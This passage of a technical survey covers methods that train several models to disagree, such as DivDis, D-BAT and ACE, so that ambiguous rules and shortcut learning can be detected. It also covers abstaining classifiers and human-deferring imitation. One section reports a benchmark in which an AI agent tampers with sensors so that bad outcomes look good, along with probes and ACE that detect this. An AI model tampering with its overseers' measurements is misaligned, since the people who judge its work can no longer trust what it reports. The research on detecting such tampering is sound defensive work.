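Once the heads differ, someone has to identify the one that learned the intended rule. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions, Σᵢ≠ⱼ |*fᵢ*(*x*) − *fⱼ*(*x*)|, and ask a person to label the few with the highest totals. They then keep the head that gets most of these right. In the example, the animal and background heads give the same answer for a cow on grass, so labelling that photograph would not help choose between them. They give opposite answers for a cow on sand, so the single label "cow" is enough to pick out the animal head, as one label was enough to decide between the two tank rules.

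In practice, each head is usually wrong on some of the examples where the two disagree. If the better head is right on 80% of these examples, one label identifies it 80% of the time, and a majority over 15 labels identifies it 99.6% of the time. Most of the DivDis experiments use two heads and 16 labels.

A developer can also label examples chosen at random, which has the advantage that the labelling can start before training ends. Lee and colleagues prove that

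*m* = (2/Δ²) ln(2*N*/δ)

random labels are enough to find the best of *N* heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the runner-up. The size of the network does not appear in the formula. For the four photographs, the animal head makes no errors and the background head errs half the time, so Δ is 0.5, and the formula gives 36 labels for 95% certainty. That is a cautious figure. Half of all random photographs separate the two heads, so five labels would include at least one such photograph 97% of the time.

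Choosing between the heads sometimes requires no new labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, on the images that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle. It highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, so a person who knew that the label meant the vehicle could choose a head by looking at a single training image.

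DivDis makes all its queries in one stage, to choose among its heads. The developer then discards the other heads, and the chosen head makes predictions on every later input without further queries, whereas a KWIK learner can make a query at any time.

### D-BAT and training in sequence

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time and named it D-BAT. It trains separate networks one after another. The first gets ordinary training, so it usually learns the easiest rule. The second minimises

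loss on the labelled data + α Σ *A*(*x*)

where the sum runs over the unlabelled examples, the developer chooses the weight α, and

*A*(*x*) = −ln [ *p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0) ]

Here *p*₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The bracket is the chance that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its label at random according to its own probabilities. If both give a 90% probability that a picture shows a cow, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network switches to 90% for a camel, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Where the first network gives each label 50%, the bracket is 0.5 whatever the second network predicts, so the penalty does not push the second network toward either label.

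The theory behind D-BAT assumes that the intended rule fits both the labelled data and the target data. The intended rule is then among the rules that fit the labelled data, so the first network's error rate on the target data can't exceed its rate of disagreement with whichever of those rules disagrees with it most. If that rule disagrees with it on 3% of the target examples, the first network is wrong on at most 3%. This is the KWIK argument about unanimous hypotheses, restated for rates of disagreement, and it also requires the true rule to be among the candidates.

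It also depends on training finding the rival model that disagrees most. Training can't directly maximise a count of disagreements, so it minimises a smooth substitute, and the model that minimises the substitute may not be the one that disagrees most. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that this happens with the loss in a related method, which trains an ensemble to disagree in order to detect harmful distribution shifts. The proof does not settle whether D-BAT's loss has the same problem.

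Pagliardini and colleagues prove that their objective works in a setting like the cow and camel example. Two binary features both equal the label in the training data, the first network uses one of them, and the unlabelled data contain only the feature combinations that never occurred in training. If the first network classifies by the ground, the second must answer "cow" wherever the first answers "camel", and the rule that does this while fitting the labelled data is to classify by the animal.

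Mutual information gives the wrong result on unlabelled data of the kind used in that proof. If all the unlabelled photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the animal head and the background head always give opposite answers, and their mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this as an objection to DivDis. In a two-dimensional version with unlabelled points only in the conflicting regions, they found that minimising mutual information led to a wrong, diagonal boundary. In Lee and colleagues' toy experiment, however, the unlabelled points cover all four regions, and the two desired rules are independent.

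In general, if a share *c* of the unlabelled photographs are conflicting, divided equally between cows and camels, the mutual information between the animal and background heads is

ln 2 + *c* ln *c* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *c*)

This is zero when half of the photographs are conflicting, 0.49 when 5% are, and 0.69 when all of them are. Plain disagreement has the opposite weakness, because D-BAT's penalty applies to every unlabelled example, including a cow on grass, where the two networks ought to agree. Pagliardini and colleagues note that too large an α can cause the second network to make errors when the first is already right. They used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001, the smallest for tissue slides.

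The two networks are trained in sequence because training them together was unstable. Joint training also tended to produce two fairly complicated rules and lose the simplest one, which might have been the rule the developer wanted.

### Perpendicular gradients

The earliest of the three methods needs no unlabelled data during training. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients. A gradient here is a list of numbers showing how much a model's output changes when each part of its input changes slightly. A model that uses only the ground in a photograph has a large gradient at the pixels of the ground and almost none at the pixels of the animal. The objective is

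Σᵢ Fit(*i*) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇*gᵢ*(*hₖ*) · ∇*gⱼ*(*hₖ*)

where *hₖ* is the *k*-th labelled example, or a pretrained network's representation of it, and ∇*gᵢ* is the gradient of model *i*'s highest score. The dot multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when two models respond to the same parts of the input.

In the earlier example with one training point, *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 and *y* = 2, the models 2*x*₁ and 2*x*₂ both fit. Their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the dot product is 0, whereas two copies of the first model would give 4. For a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the two models predict 2 and 0. Since all the models must give the same predictions at the training points, different gradients make their predictions diverge as inputs move away from those points.

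Teney and colleagues train up to 96 small classifiers in parallel. They first tried training them in sequence but gave that up because each new model differed only slightly from the last. For example, it would use another pixel of the same digit, never a different part of the picture. D-BAT may avoid this because it compares the models' answers instead of their gradients. A network that uses another pixel of the same digit still gives the same answers, so D-BAT's penalty does not fall.

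Two models can also satisfy a gradient penalty while giving the same answer for every real picture. An image has thousands of pixels, so the models' gradients can be perpendicular just because they respond differently to isolated specks that never occur in photographs. The follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding*, adds a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to directions in which natural images actually vary. Learning those directions takes unlabelled images, ideally from the new conditions, so the method gives up some of its independence from target data, but it needs fewer models. The follow-up also replaces the product of gradients with their squared cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular gradients and 1 for both identical and exactly opposite ones, so it penalizes opposites as DivDis does.

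### Results when the cue always matches the label

All the results in this part and the next were reported by the researchers who developed the methods, and were obtained with image networks of the time and published in 2021 and 2022.

Lee and colleagues removed from several standard datasets every training example in which the accidental cue did not match the label. The cue then predicts the label perfectly, which is called complete correlation. In Waterbirds, for example, every remaining training picture shows a water bird on water or a land bird on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is each model's accuracy on its weakest subgroup. Random guessing would give 50% on the image tasks and 33% on the sentence task. Group DRO trains a network to do well on its worst group.

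| Label | Cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Rated "attractive" | Smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

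DivDis outperforms the other methods by a wide margin in most rows of the table, but the comparison favours it. Group DRO works by giving more weight to examples that break the correlation, and the training data here contain none. DivDis also uses unlabelled target pictures and labels for a few of them, while the other methods use no target pictures in training. On wavy hair, DivDis does worse than ordinary training.

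An ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% on the altered Waterbirds, against 82.4% for DivDis with two heads. When the researchers used the same kind of label query to choose between the two ordinary networks, accuracy rose only to 36.0%. Choosing between networks does not help much if neither has learned to recognise the bird. DivDis with 4 target labels also had higher worst-group accuracy than either of two methods that retrain a network or its last layer on 128 target labels.

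A single ordinary network scores 7.0% and an ensemble of two scores 34.8%, so the size of the gain seems to depend heavily on the baseline. Both scores are well below what guessing would achieve.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on similar artificial tasks. In one, the colour of a digit reveals its value. In the others, each picture combines a handwritten zero or one with a coat or dress, or with a car or truck. In the test pictures, the easier feature no longer predicts the label, but the harder one does. The table gives average accuracy for the better of the two networks. In the last column, the unlabelled pictures are of a different kind than the test pictures, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks.

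| Intended feature | Easy cue | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | Colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Coat or dress | Digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck | Digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The colour experiment in the last column uses only the digits 0 to 4, and ordinary training scores 27.1% on it. The unlabelled data do not have to match the test data exactly, but the match matters more when the intended feature is harder to learn. On vehicles, D-BAT scored only eight points above guessing when the unlabelled data were unrelated pictures.

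Teney and colleagues trained models on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the pictures is enough to determine the label. Each column below covers one picture and gives the accuracy of the best model in a collection when only that picture is informative. The ceiling is the accuracy reached by training on such collages.

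| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 32 seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The first row is another case in which changing the seed reveals nothing, since all 32 ordinary models use the digit and none does better than chance on any other picture. With the penalty, each of the four pictures has some models in the collection that use it. But the researchers used test results to pick the best model for each column, which a developer could not do. They present the resulting scores as the performance that a perfect selection method would reach.

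Both later groups compared the gradient penalty with their own methods and found it much weaker with two models. On the altered Waterbirds, it scored 33.4%, about the same as the ordinary ensemble. On the collages, Lee and colleagues report that DivDis with 4 heads did about as well as the gradient penalty with up to 16 models, and that their version of the penalty found only the digit when they doubled the image resolution. Both groups were testing a competing method, and they used few models, although the penalty was designed for dozens. With 96 models, the penalty beats DivDis on three of the four pictures.

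### Results on standard benchmarks

Real data seldom have a perfect cue. In the standard version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures, and the remaining 5% give evidence against the background rule. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, which uses such evidence. It trains a network, finds the training examples the network gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on them.

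The comparison between DivDis and JTT depends on how developers tune each method. They can choose settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires someone to have labelled the cue in a validation set, or by average accuracy, which does not. Lee and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
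|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

In the standard version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the cue is gender. When group labels are available for tuning, DivDis is far behind JTT on CelebA and barely beats guessing. Without group labels it does better than JTT on both datasets, though its 55% on CelebA is too low to be useful. *Just Train Twice* reports that group DRO, which uses group labels for every training example, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. A developer who knows the cue and has examples where it fails does better to use them directly.

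On tissue slides from a new hospital, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best earlier method that also used unlabelled slides. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled slides from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with slides from another hospital. The follow-up to the gradient penalty scored 82.5%, according to Lee and colleagues. These are among the best results for diverse-hypothesis training on unaltered data. But ordinary models with equal in-distribution scores can differ by tens of points on this dataset, so a lead of under four points over another method's published figure is weak evidence of a better method.

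Gains elsewhere are smaller. On photographs of household objects in an unfamiliar visual style, D-BAT with two networks improved accuracy from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the noise. On standard Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7% on average. Teney and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, where it improved the best of 64 models from 64.9% to 67.1%. The best model was again selected on test data.

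Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on the chest drain problem. It raised the AUC for pneumothoraces without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, a small improvement for the patients who matter most. The AUC for those with a drain was almost unchanged, at 0.902 against 0.904. The researchers chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half had drains, which is possible only if someone has already identified the drain as the cue.

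Pagliardini and colleagues measured how confident D-BAT ensembles are on unfamiliar pictures. They trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of photograph, with the D-BAT networks also trained to disagree on pictures of five other classes. They then showed the ensembles pictures from an entirely different collection, which tests whether the disagreement carries over to new kinds of picture. Ordinary ensembles often gave an answer with more than 90% probability, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 92.0% for ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT ensembles.

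### What the methods assume

DivDis and D-BAT need unlabelled data in which the cue does not always match the label. If every unlabelled cow also stands on grass, the animal head and the background head give identical answers, and the independence term treats them as copies. A developer who collects target data from the same kind of place as the training data therefore gets no benefit. Having too few conflicting examples also causes problems. When they make up 5% of the unlabelled data, the two intended heads still have a mutual information of 0.49 nats, so the term pushes them to disagree on photographs where the cue and label agree, and one head must be wrong. Lee and colleagues mostly tested DivDis on target data where the cue was roughly uninformative, which is the most favourable case.

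Labelled data from several sources don't remove this requirement. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across sources. It proves that when the accidental cue does not vary across sources, even unlimited data can fail to identify the right features. In one setting where the cue varies, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures the variation, so halving the variation quadruples the data needed.

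The unlabelled data must also not be too easy to tell from the labelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if a network can learn this difference more easily than a new feature, it will use the difference to disagree on the unlabelled examples and learn nothing useful. Larger networks do this more readily. This is a real risk with tissue slides from different hospitals, and it may be one reason D-BAT needed such a small α there.

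The developer has to fix the number of models in advance without knowing how many rules fit the training data. On the four-picture collages, DivDis scored 66.5% on house numbers with two heads and 75.1% with four. Lee and colleagues say the correct number is crucial. Teney and colleagues expect that too few models will mix the intended feature with an accidental one, and that too many will split the intended rule into parts. They don't guarantee that any collection will contain the right model. If none of the heads has learned the intended rule, the developer can only use labels to pick the least bad one.

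Heads that take their features from a fixed, pretrained network, as in most of the gradient experiments, also can't use any information that network has discarded. Pagliardini and colleagues give this as a reason to train whole networks separately, though that takes much more compute.

Finally, a person must be able to supply the missing information. In DivDis, that person labels up to 16 of the most disputed examples. D-BAT chooses between the networks using a labelled validation set, which in the artificial tasks consists of pictures where the cue is random. Labelling a cow on sand is easy, but labelling a disputed patch of tissue takes a pathologist, and the examples the models disagree on most may include some that experts also find hard.

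## Independent tests of these methods and their use as ambiguity detectors

The original tests of DivDis and D-BAT mostly used unlabelled data that suited the methods. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) later compared the two by running their published code on the same data. It varied the mix of cue and label in the unlabelled data, the type of network and the number of models. Its figures assume that the best of the trained models is always chosen, so a developer who has to choose with a few labels could get somewhat worse results.

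### The mix of cue and label

DivDis trains its models to give independent answers. When there are two equally common answers, this means the models disagree on half of the unlabelled pictures. D-BAT trains its models to disagree on all of them. DivDis therefore works best when the cue points to the wrong label in about half of these pictures, and D-BAT works best when it does so in all of them.

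Benoit and colleagues work out the consequences for points in a square. The correct label depends on whether a point lies left or right of the centre, and the cue is whether it lies above or below it. The training points fill two opposite quarters of the square, where the two rules agree. Every classifier is a straight line through the centre. The first model has already learned the cue, so its line is horizontal, and the second model should find the vertical line.

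DivDis chooses a line that disagrees with the first model on half of the unlabelled points. If half of those points are conflicting, the vertical line does this. If all of them are conflicting, the line has to cut through the middle of the conflicting quarters at 45 degrees, and it gets half of the conflicting points wrong. With 75% conflicting, the angle is about 56 degrees. D-BAT finds the vertical line when every unlabelled point is conflicting. When only half are conflicting, it tends towards the horizontal line with the labels swapped, which contradicts the first model everywhere, including on the training data.

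The same pattern appeared on images that join a digit to a vehicle, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix differed from each method's best one. Tuning the weight on the disagreement term did not remove the pattern. The effect was much smaller on CelebA portraits, where hair colour was the label and gender was a cue that always matched it in training. The table gives average accuracy, with DivDis altered to train its models one after another, as D-BAT does.

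| Conflicting share of the unlabelled portraits | D-BAT | DivDis, in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method performs best at the share of conflicting portraits that the theory predicts, but only by one or two points, and D-BAT has no advantage over DivDis when that share is 100%. Performance drops much more when there are no conflicting portraits.

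### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network affected the results as much as the choice of method. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training. The D-BAT column is for its second network, and the DivDis column is for its better head.

| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
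|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Transformer | With labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Transformer | Without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

Both methods do best with the network in the second row, which their developers also used. DivDis does worse than ordinary training when the network is the transformer pretrained on labels. Even its best result, 70.5%, is 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported on this task. Benoit's group used another version of the dataset and turned off data augmentation, either of which might explain the gap.

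On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of household objects, DivDis scored below ordinary training with seven of the ten networks. Replacing the pretrained ResNet-50 with a transformer pretrained with labels raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 58.3% to 75.9%, and D-BAT added another 3.3 points. ImageNet scores didn't help in choosing a network, since the MAE transformer had the highest score but was not the best on either task.

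Pretraining matters because these methods readily find rules that are natural for a network but are not what people meant. Benoit and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes split into two labels of five classes each. They labelled images by a given rule, trained two fresh networks on those labels, and measured how often the two agreed on new images. Agreement was 63% for labels that were random outside the original training set, 83% for the intended rule, and 82% and 81% for the rules found by D-BAT and DivDis. By this measure, the discovered rules were about as natural for a network as the intended one, but they gave the intended label only 60% and 57% of the time.

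The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers built a training set that fitted three rules: the intended one, one that a fully connected network tends to learn, and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. They then made two sets of unlabelled images. In the first, the intended label always contradicted the fully connected network's rule and was unrelated to the ResNet's. In the second, they swapped the roles of these two rules.

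| Rule that the intended label always contradicts | D-BAT with the fully connected network | D-BAT with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's favourite | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's favourite | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The researchers compare this construction to an adversarial attack, so it does not show how often such reversals occur naturally. But it means a developer cannot measure the conflicting share from the data alone, because the share depends on which shortcut the first network learns, and the developer usually doesn't know that in advance.

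### Adding more models

In theory, training more models may not make it more likely that one of them learns the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues prove that for *N* target examples, there can be 2*N* − 1 models, any two of which agree on at most half of the examples and none of which is right on more than half.

Suppose the correct answers for four unlabelled photographs are cow, cow, camel, camel, or 0011 if 0 stands for cow and 1 for camel. The seven sets of answers 0000, 1111, 0101, 1010, 0110, 1001 and 1100 each match 0011 in at most two places, and any two of them match each other in at most two places. A developer could collect all seven and fully satisfy the requirement for diversity, yet none would be more accurate than random guessing. Anything that makes the intended rule more likely to appear has to come from the training data or the network's inductive bias.

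The experimental results are consistent with this. With the transformer pretrained on labels, D-BAT's second network scored 57.1% on the altered Waterbirds, and its third, fourth and fifth scored about 45%. With the MoCo-v2 network, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Its score fell as the researchers raised the number of heads to 64, possibly because the loss averages over all pairs of heads, and 64 heads make 2,016 pairs. But on the four-picture collages, Lee and colleagues found that four heads did better than two. The collages have four cues, while Waterbirds has two obvious ones, so extra heads may help only when there are more rules to find.

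### Disagreeing on selected examples

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, designed a method that can be set for different mixes. The developer gives a lower bound on the share of unlabelled examples on which the rival rules differ. Training with two heads then works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled picture, compute the probability that head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 answers "camel", and the probability of the reverse.
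2. For each of these two patterns, pick the *k* pictures with the highest probability. In a batch of 64 with a bound of 10%, *k* is 3. With a bound of 50%, it is 16.
3. Train both heads on the chosen pictures as if the pattern were the correct answer. For the first pattern, the loss is the average of −ln *p*₁(cow) − ln *p*₂(camel).
4. Apply no disagreement loss to the remaining pictures.

The heads start with small random differences, and this procedure enlarges them where they are already largest. The bound rises from zero during training, so the heads commit to answers on only a few pictures at first.

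Suppose that 10% of the unlabelled pictures are conflicting, and that one head has correctly learned the animal and the other the background, each giving its answers a probability of 99%. For every picture of a cow on grass, D-BAT's penalty is −ln(2 × 0.99 × 0.01), or about 3.9, although both heads are right. DivDis's mutual information is also well above its minimum, at about 0.37 if the answers are certain. ACE's loss is close to zero because it includes only pictures on which the heads ought to disagree. But if the developer sets the bound at 50%, the loss must also include many pictures on which the two rules agree, and training pushes the heads apart there too.

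Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules minimises ACE's loss exactly when the bound for each pattern is no higher than its true share. For D-BAT, this happens only when every unlabelled picture is conflicting. For DivDis, the conflicting share has to equal

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

where *a* and *b* are the shares of unlabelled pictures to which the two rules give the label 0. This is 50% when either rule splits the pictures evenly. In a version of CelebA with a 75% conflicting share, *a* is 0.92 and *b* is 0.20, so the formula also gives 75%, and DivDis suits that mix rather than an even one.

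Training may not find the correct rules even when they minimize the loss, since they also minimize the ordinary training loss when the cue always matches the label. Results from Daniels and colleagues, who varied the conflicting share from 10% to 100% on six datasets with complete correlation, reflect this. ACE with a 10% bound outperformed the other methods at the 10% share, but its accuracy fell as the share rose, even though the bound remained valid. With a 50% bound, it was the best method at shares of 50% and above but performed poorly below that. DivDis and D-BAT had their own best results at 50% and 100% respectively, as in Benoit's experiments.

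Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on standard Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures break the pattern. The background column gives the accuracy of the head that best matches the background, which shows whether the method found the rival rule in addition to the intended one.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
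| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is within the variation between seeds. ACE is more clearly better at finding the background rule, which matters for detecting ambiguity because a learner with only an imprecise version of the rival rule will ask about the wrong pictures. All the methods have lower worst-group accuracy here than JTT tuned with group labels had in Lee and colleagues' tests (86.7%).

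This comparison also comes from the developers of one of the methods. Two of them, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and the paper describes the method as patent pending. The developers tuned every method without labels from the target data, a stricter condition than in earlier studies, but used test labels to decide which head stood for which rule.

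The two main limitations they list are that ACE is sensitive to the bound and that the heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing about an unrelated feature. To choose a bound without labels, they suggest training with several and keeping the highest one before the loss on held-out data rises sharply. The signal from this method was strong on artificial pictures and moderate on real ones, but they knew the test results when they set the cutoff.

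### Measurement tampering

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on an AI safety problem in which an agent can tamper with the sensors people use to judge its work, making the readings look good when the outcome is bad. On trusted examples, where nobody has tampered, the rules "the outcome is good" and "the sensor readings look good" give the same answers. In the benchmark, a model must tell real successes from faked ones on untrusted examples, about 10% of which are fakes.

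The agent never tampers when the outcome really is good, so the two rules can differ in only one direction. The researchers therefore used only the pattern in which the sensors indicate success but the outcome is bad, with a 10% bound. They fine-tuned two small language models, a 350-million-parameter model for a task about a diamond in a vault and a 1-billion-parameter model for a task about generated stories, and averaged the AUC over eight seeds.

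The best method on both tasks was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to recognise when sensors contradict each other. Its AUC was 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within about one point of it on the diamond task. On the stories, ACE clearly beat the simple baselines and DivDis but not the probe. The probe relies on cases of failed tampering, where some sensors still report trouble. ACE does not use these cases, so it might be more useful against an agent that always succeeds in tampering with every sensor, though the benchmark does not test that.

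This experiment used language models but still posed a yes-or-no question with a single known alternative rule. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tried related ideas on ordinary text prediction. On images, a loss that makes the members of an ensemble represent the similarities between inputs differently beat independently trained ensembles. On language modelling, neither variations of this loss nor three kinds of loss that act on the models' predictions beat them. These losses differ from DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, and the measure was average prediction error on unfamiliar text, which could miss a difference that shows up only on a shortcut.

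*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to train without separate unlabelled data. This would help developers who cannot collect pictures from the new conditions, but they would have less control over how the models learn to differ.

### Refusing to answer

A head chosen by any of these methods gives an answer for every later input, whereas the MIRI researchers wanted a system that detects ambiguous cases as they arise. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for a classifier that may abstain. The classifier receives labelled examples from a training source and a set of unlabelled test examples from any source, even examples chosen by an adversary who knows the whole system.

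The classifier decides where to abstain by searching for rival rules within a given class:

1. Find a rule *h* that fits the training examples.
2. Look for a rival that agrees with *h* on the training examples and disagrees with it on as many test examples as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a small share ε of the test examples, abstain wherever the two differ, and search again for a rival on the rest.
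4. Stop when no such rival remains.

The true rule fits the training examples, so the search always includes it as a possible rival to *h*. When the search stops, the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test examples among those still answered, so the classifier makes few errors. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, or 20 if ε is 5%.

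The classifier also rarely refuses examples like those it was trained on. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes inside one interval of a line", *d* is 2. Ignoring logarithmic factors, two rules that agree on *n* training examples differ on at most about *d*/*n* of the training source. Over 1/ε rounds, the classifier therefore refuses at most about *d*/(*n*ε) of the source. Setting this equal to ε gives ε = √(*d*/*n*), the error rate that *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) reports for the method. With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the rate is about 1%, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

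The learner needs access to the unlabelled test examples. Suppose the true rule is "yes inside one interval" and every training example is labelled "no". The interval could be in any gap between training examples, so a learner that knew nothing about the test examples would have to refuse almost everywhere. If it knows that 40 of 100 test examples fall in one gap, it can refuse those 40. If each gap contains at most one test example, the learner can answer "no" throughout and make at most one error. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test examples requires both abstention and access to those examples.

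The bound is not very informative for neural networks. A network with 25 million weights has a VC dimension of at least roughly that order, so with a million training images √(*d*/*n*) would be at least about 5, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The search for the best rival would also be only approximate. In the tank example, with the type rule and the brightness rule, the method makes no errors on the pictures it classifies, but it refuses many. If the four combinations of tank and weather are equally common in the test set, the two rules disagree on half of the pictures, and the classifier refuses that half.

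### A warning from ten examples

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg et al., 2022) turns the search for a rival into a statistical test for neural networks, called Detectron. It tests whether a whole batch of new inputs is likely to cause trouble, rather than deciding which inputs to refuse. The method trains a second classifier to match the original on familiar data and contradict it on the new batch. Matching the original on familiar data makes it hard to disagree on similar inputs, so if the second classifier disagrees easily on the new batch, the training data did not determine the labels of those inputs.

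To judge whether a disagreement rate is unusually high, the developer repeats the procedure on batches from the original source, which shows what rate to expect without a shift. Suppose the second classifier typically contradicts the original on two out of ten familiar inputs. If disagreements on different inputs were independent, it would contradict the original on six or more out of ten only about 0.6% of the time. A batch of ten can therefore be enough for a warning, and the researchers report detecting harmful shifts with as few as ten test examples. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends the test when there are fewer than 100 new examples, because it needs little tuning and outperforms other tests at that size.

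Detectron's loss differs from ACE's in what it asks of a disagreeing model. When the original classifier picks class 3 out of three classes, the loss for contradicting it is

−½ (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the other two classes. The lowest possible value is 0.69, when both are 50%. A model that gives class 1 a probability of 98% and the other classes 1% each gets 2.31. The second classifier therefore learns to reject the original answer without committing itself to a particular alternative. This is enough for an alarm, but it does not yield a clear rival rule to show to a person. ACE trains for confident disagreement because it needs rules that someone can choose between. With only two classes, this difference disappears.

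As with D-BAT, a flexible network may disagree on new inputs only because it can recognise them as new, which here would cause a false alarm. Limiting the second classifier's training should make this rarer. The test can also miss a harmful shift, either because every classifier that training can reach shares the same shortcut or because training on the smooth loss doesn't find the one that disagrees most. A low disagreement rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger.

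### Imitation that defers to a person

An agent whose actions change its surroundings faces a further difficulty, because one mistake may lead to situations its training never covered. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. They describe their results as the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments, where earlier theory covered only behavior in the limit.

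Their agent keeps a list of possible policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and updates the probability of each as it watches the demonstrator. At each step it considers only the most probable policies. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest that any of these policies gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose there are two leading policies and two actions, braking and driving on. If one policy brakes with probability 70% and the other with probability 60%, the agent has a 60% chance of braking, a 30% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of asking. If the policies brake with probabilities 90% and 20%, those chances become 20%, 10% and 70%. The more the policies disagree, the more often the agent asks. Each answer is also evidence about which policy is right, so the agent asks less often over time.

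If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theory guarantees a limit on how likely it can become with the agent acting. Nobody has to define what counts as dangerous, but the demonstrator must reliably avoid the danger. The theory also assumes that the demonstrator's policy is on the list of policies and starts with a probability above zero. A longer list leaves less initial probability for each policy, so the agent may need more evidence before it can rely on the true one.

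### Comparison with KWIK learning

The table compares the methods above with KWIK learning, in which a learner must either answer correctly or say that it doesn't know.

| Method | Rules it considers | Unlabelled data from the new conditions | Questions to a person | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
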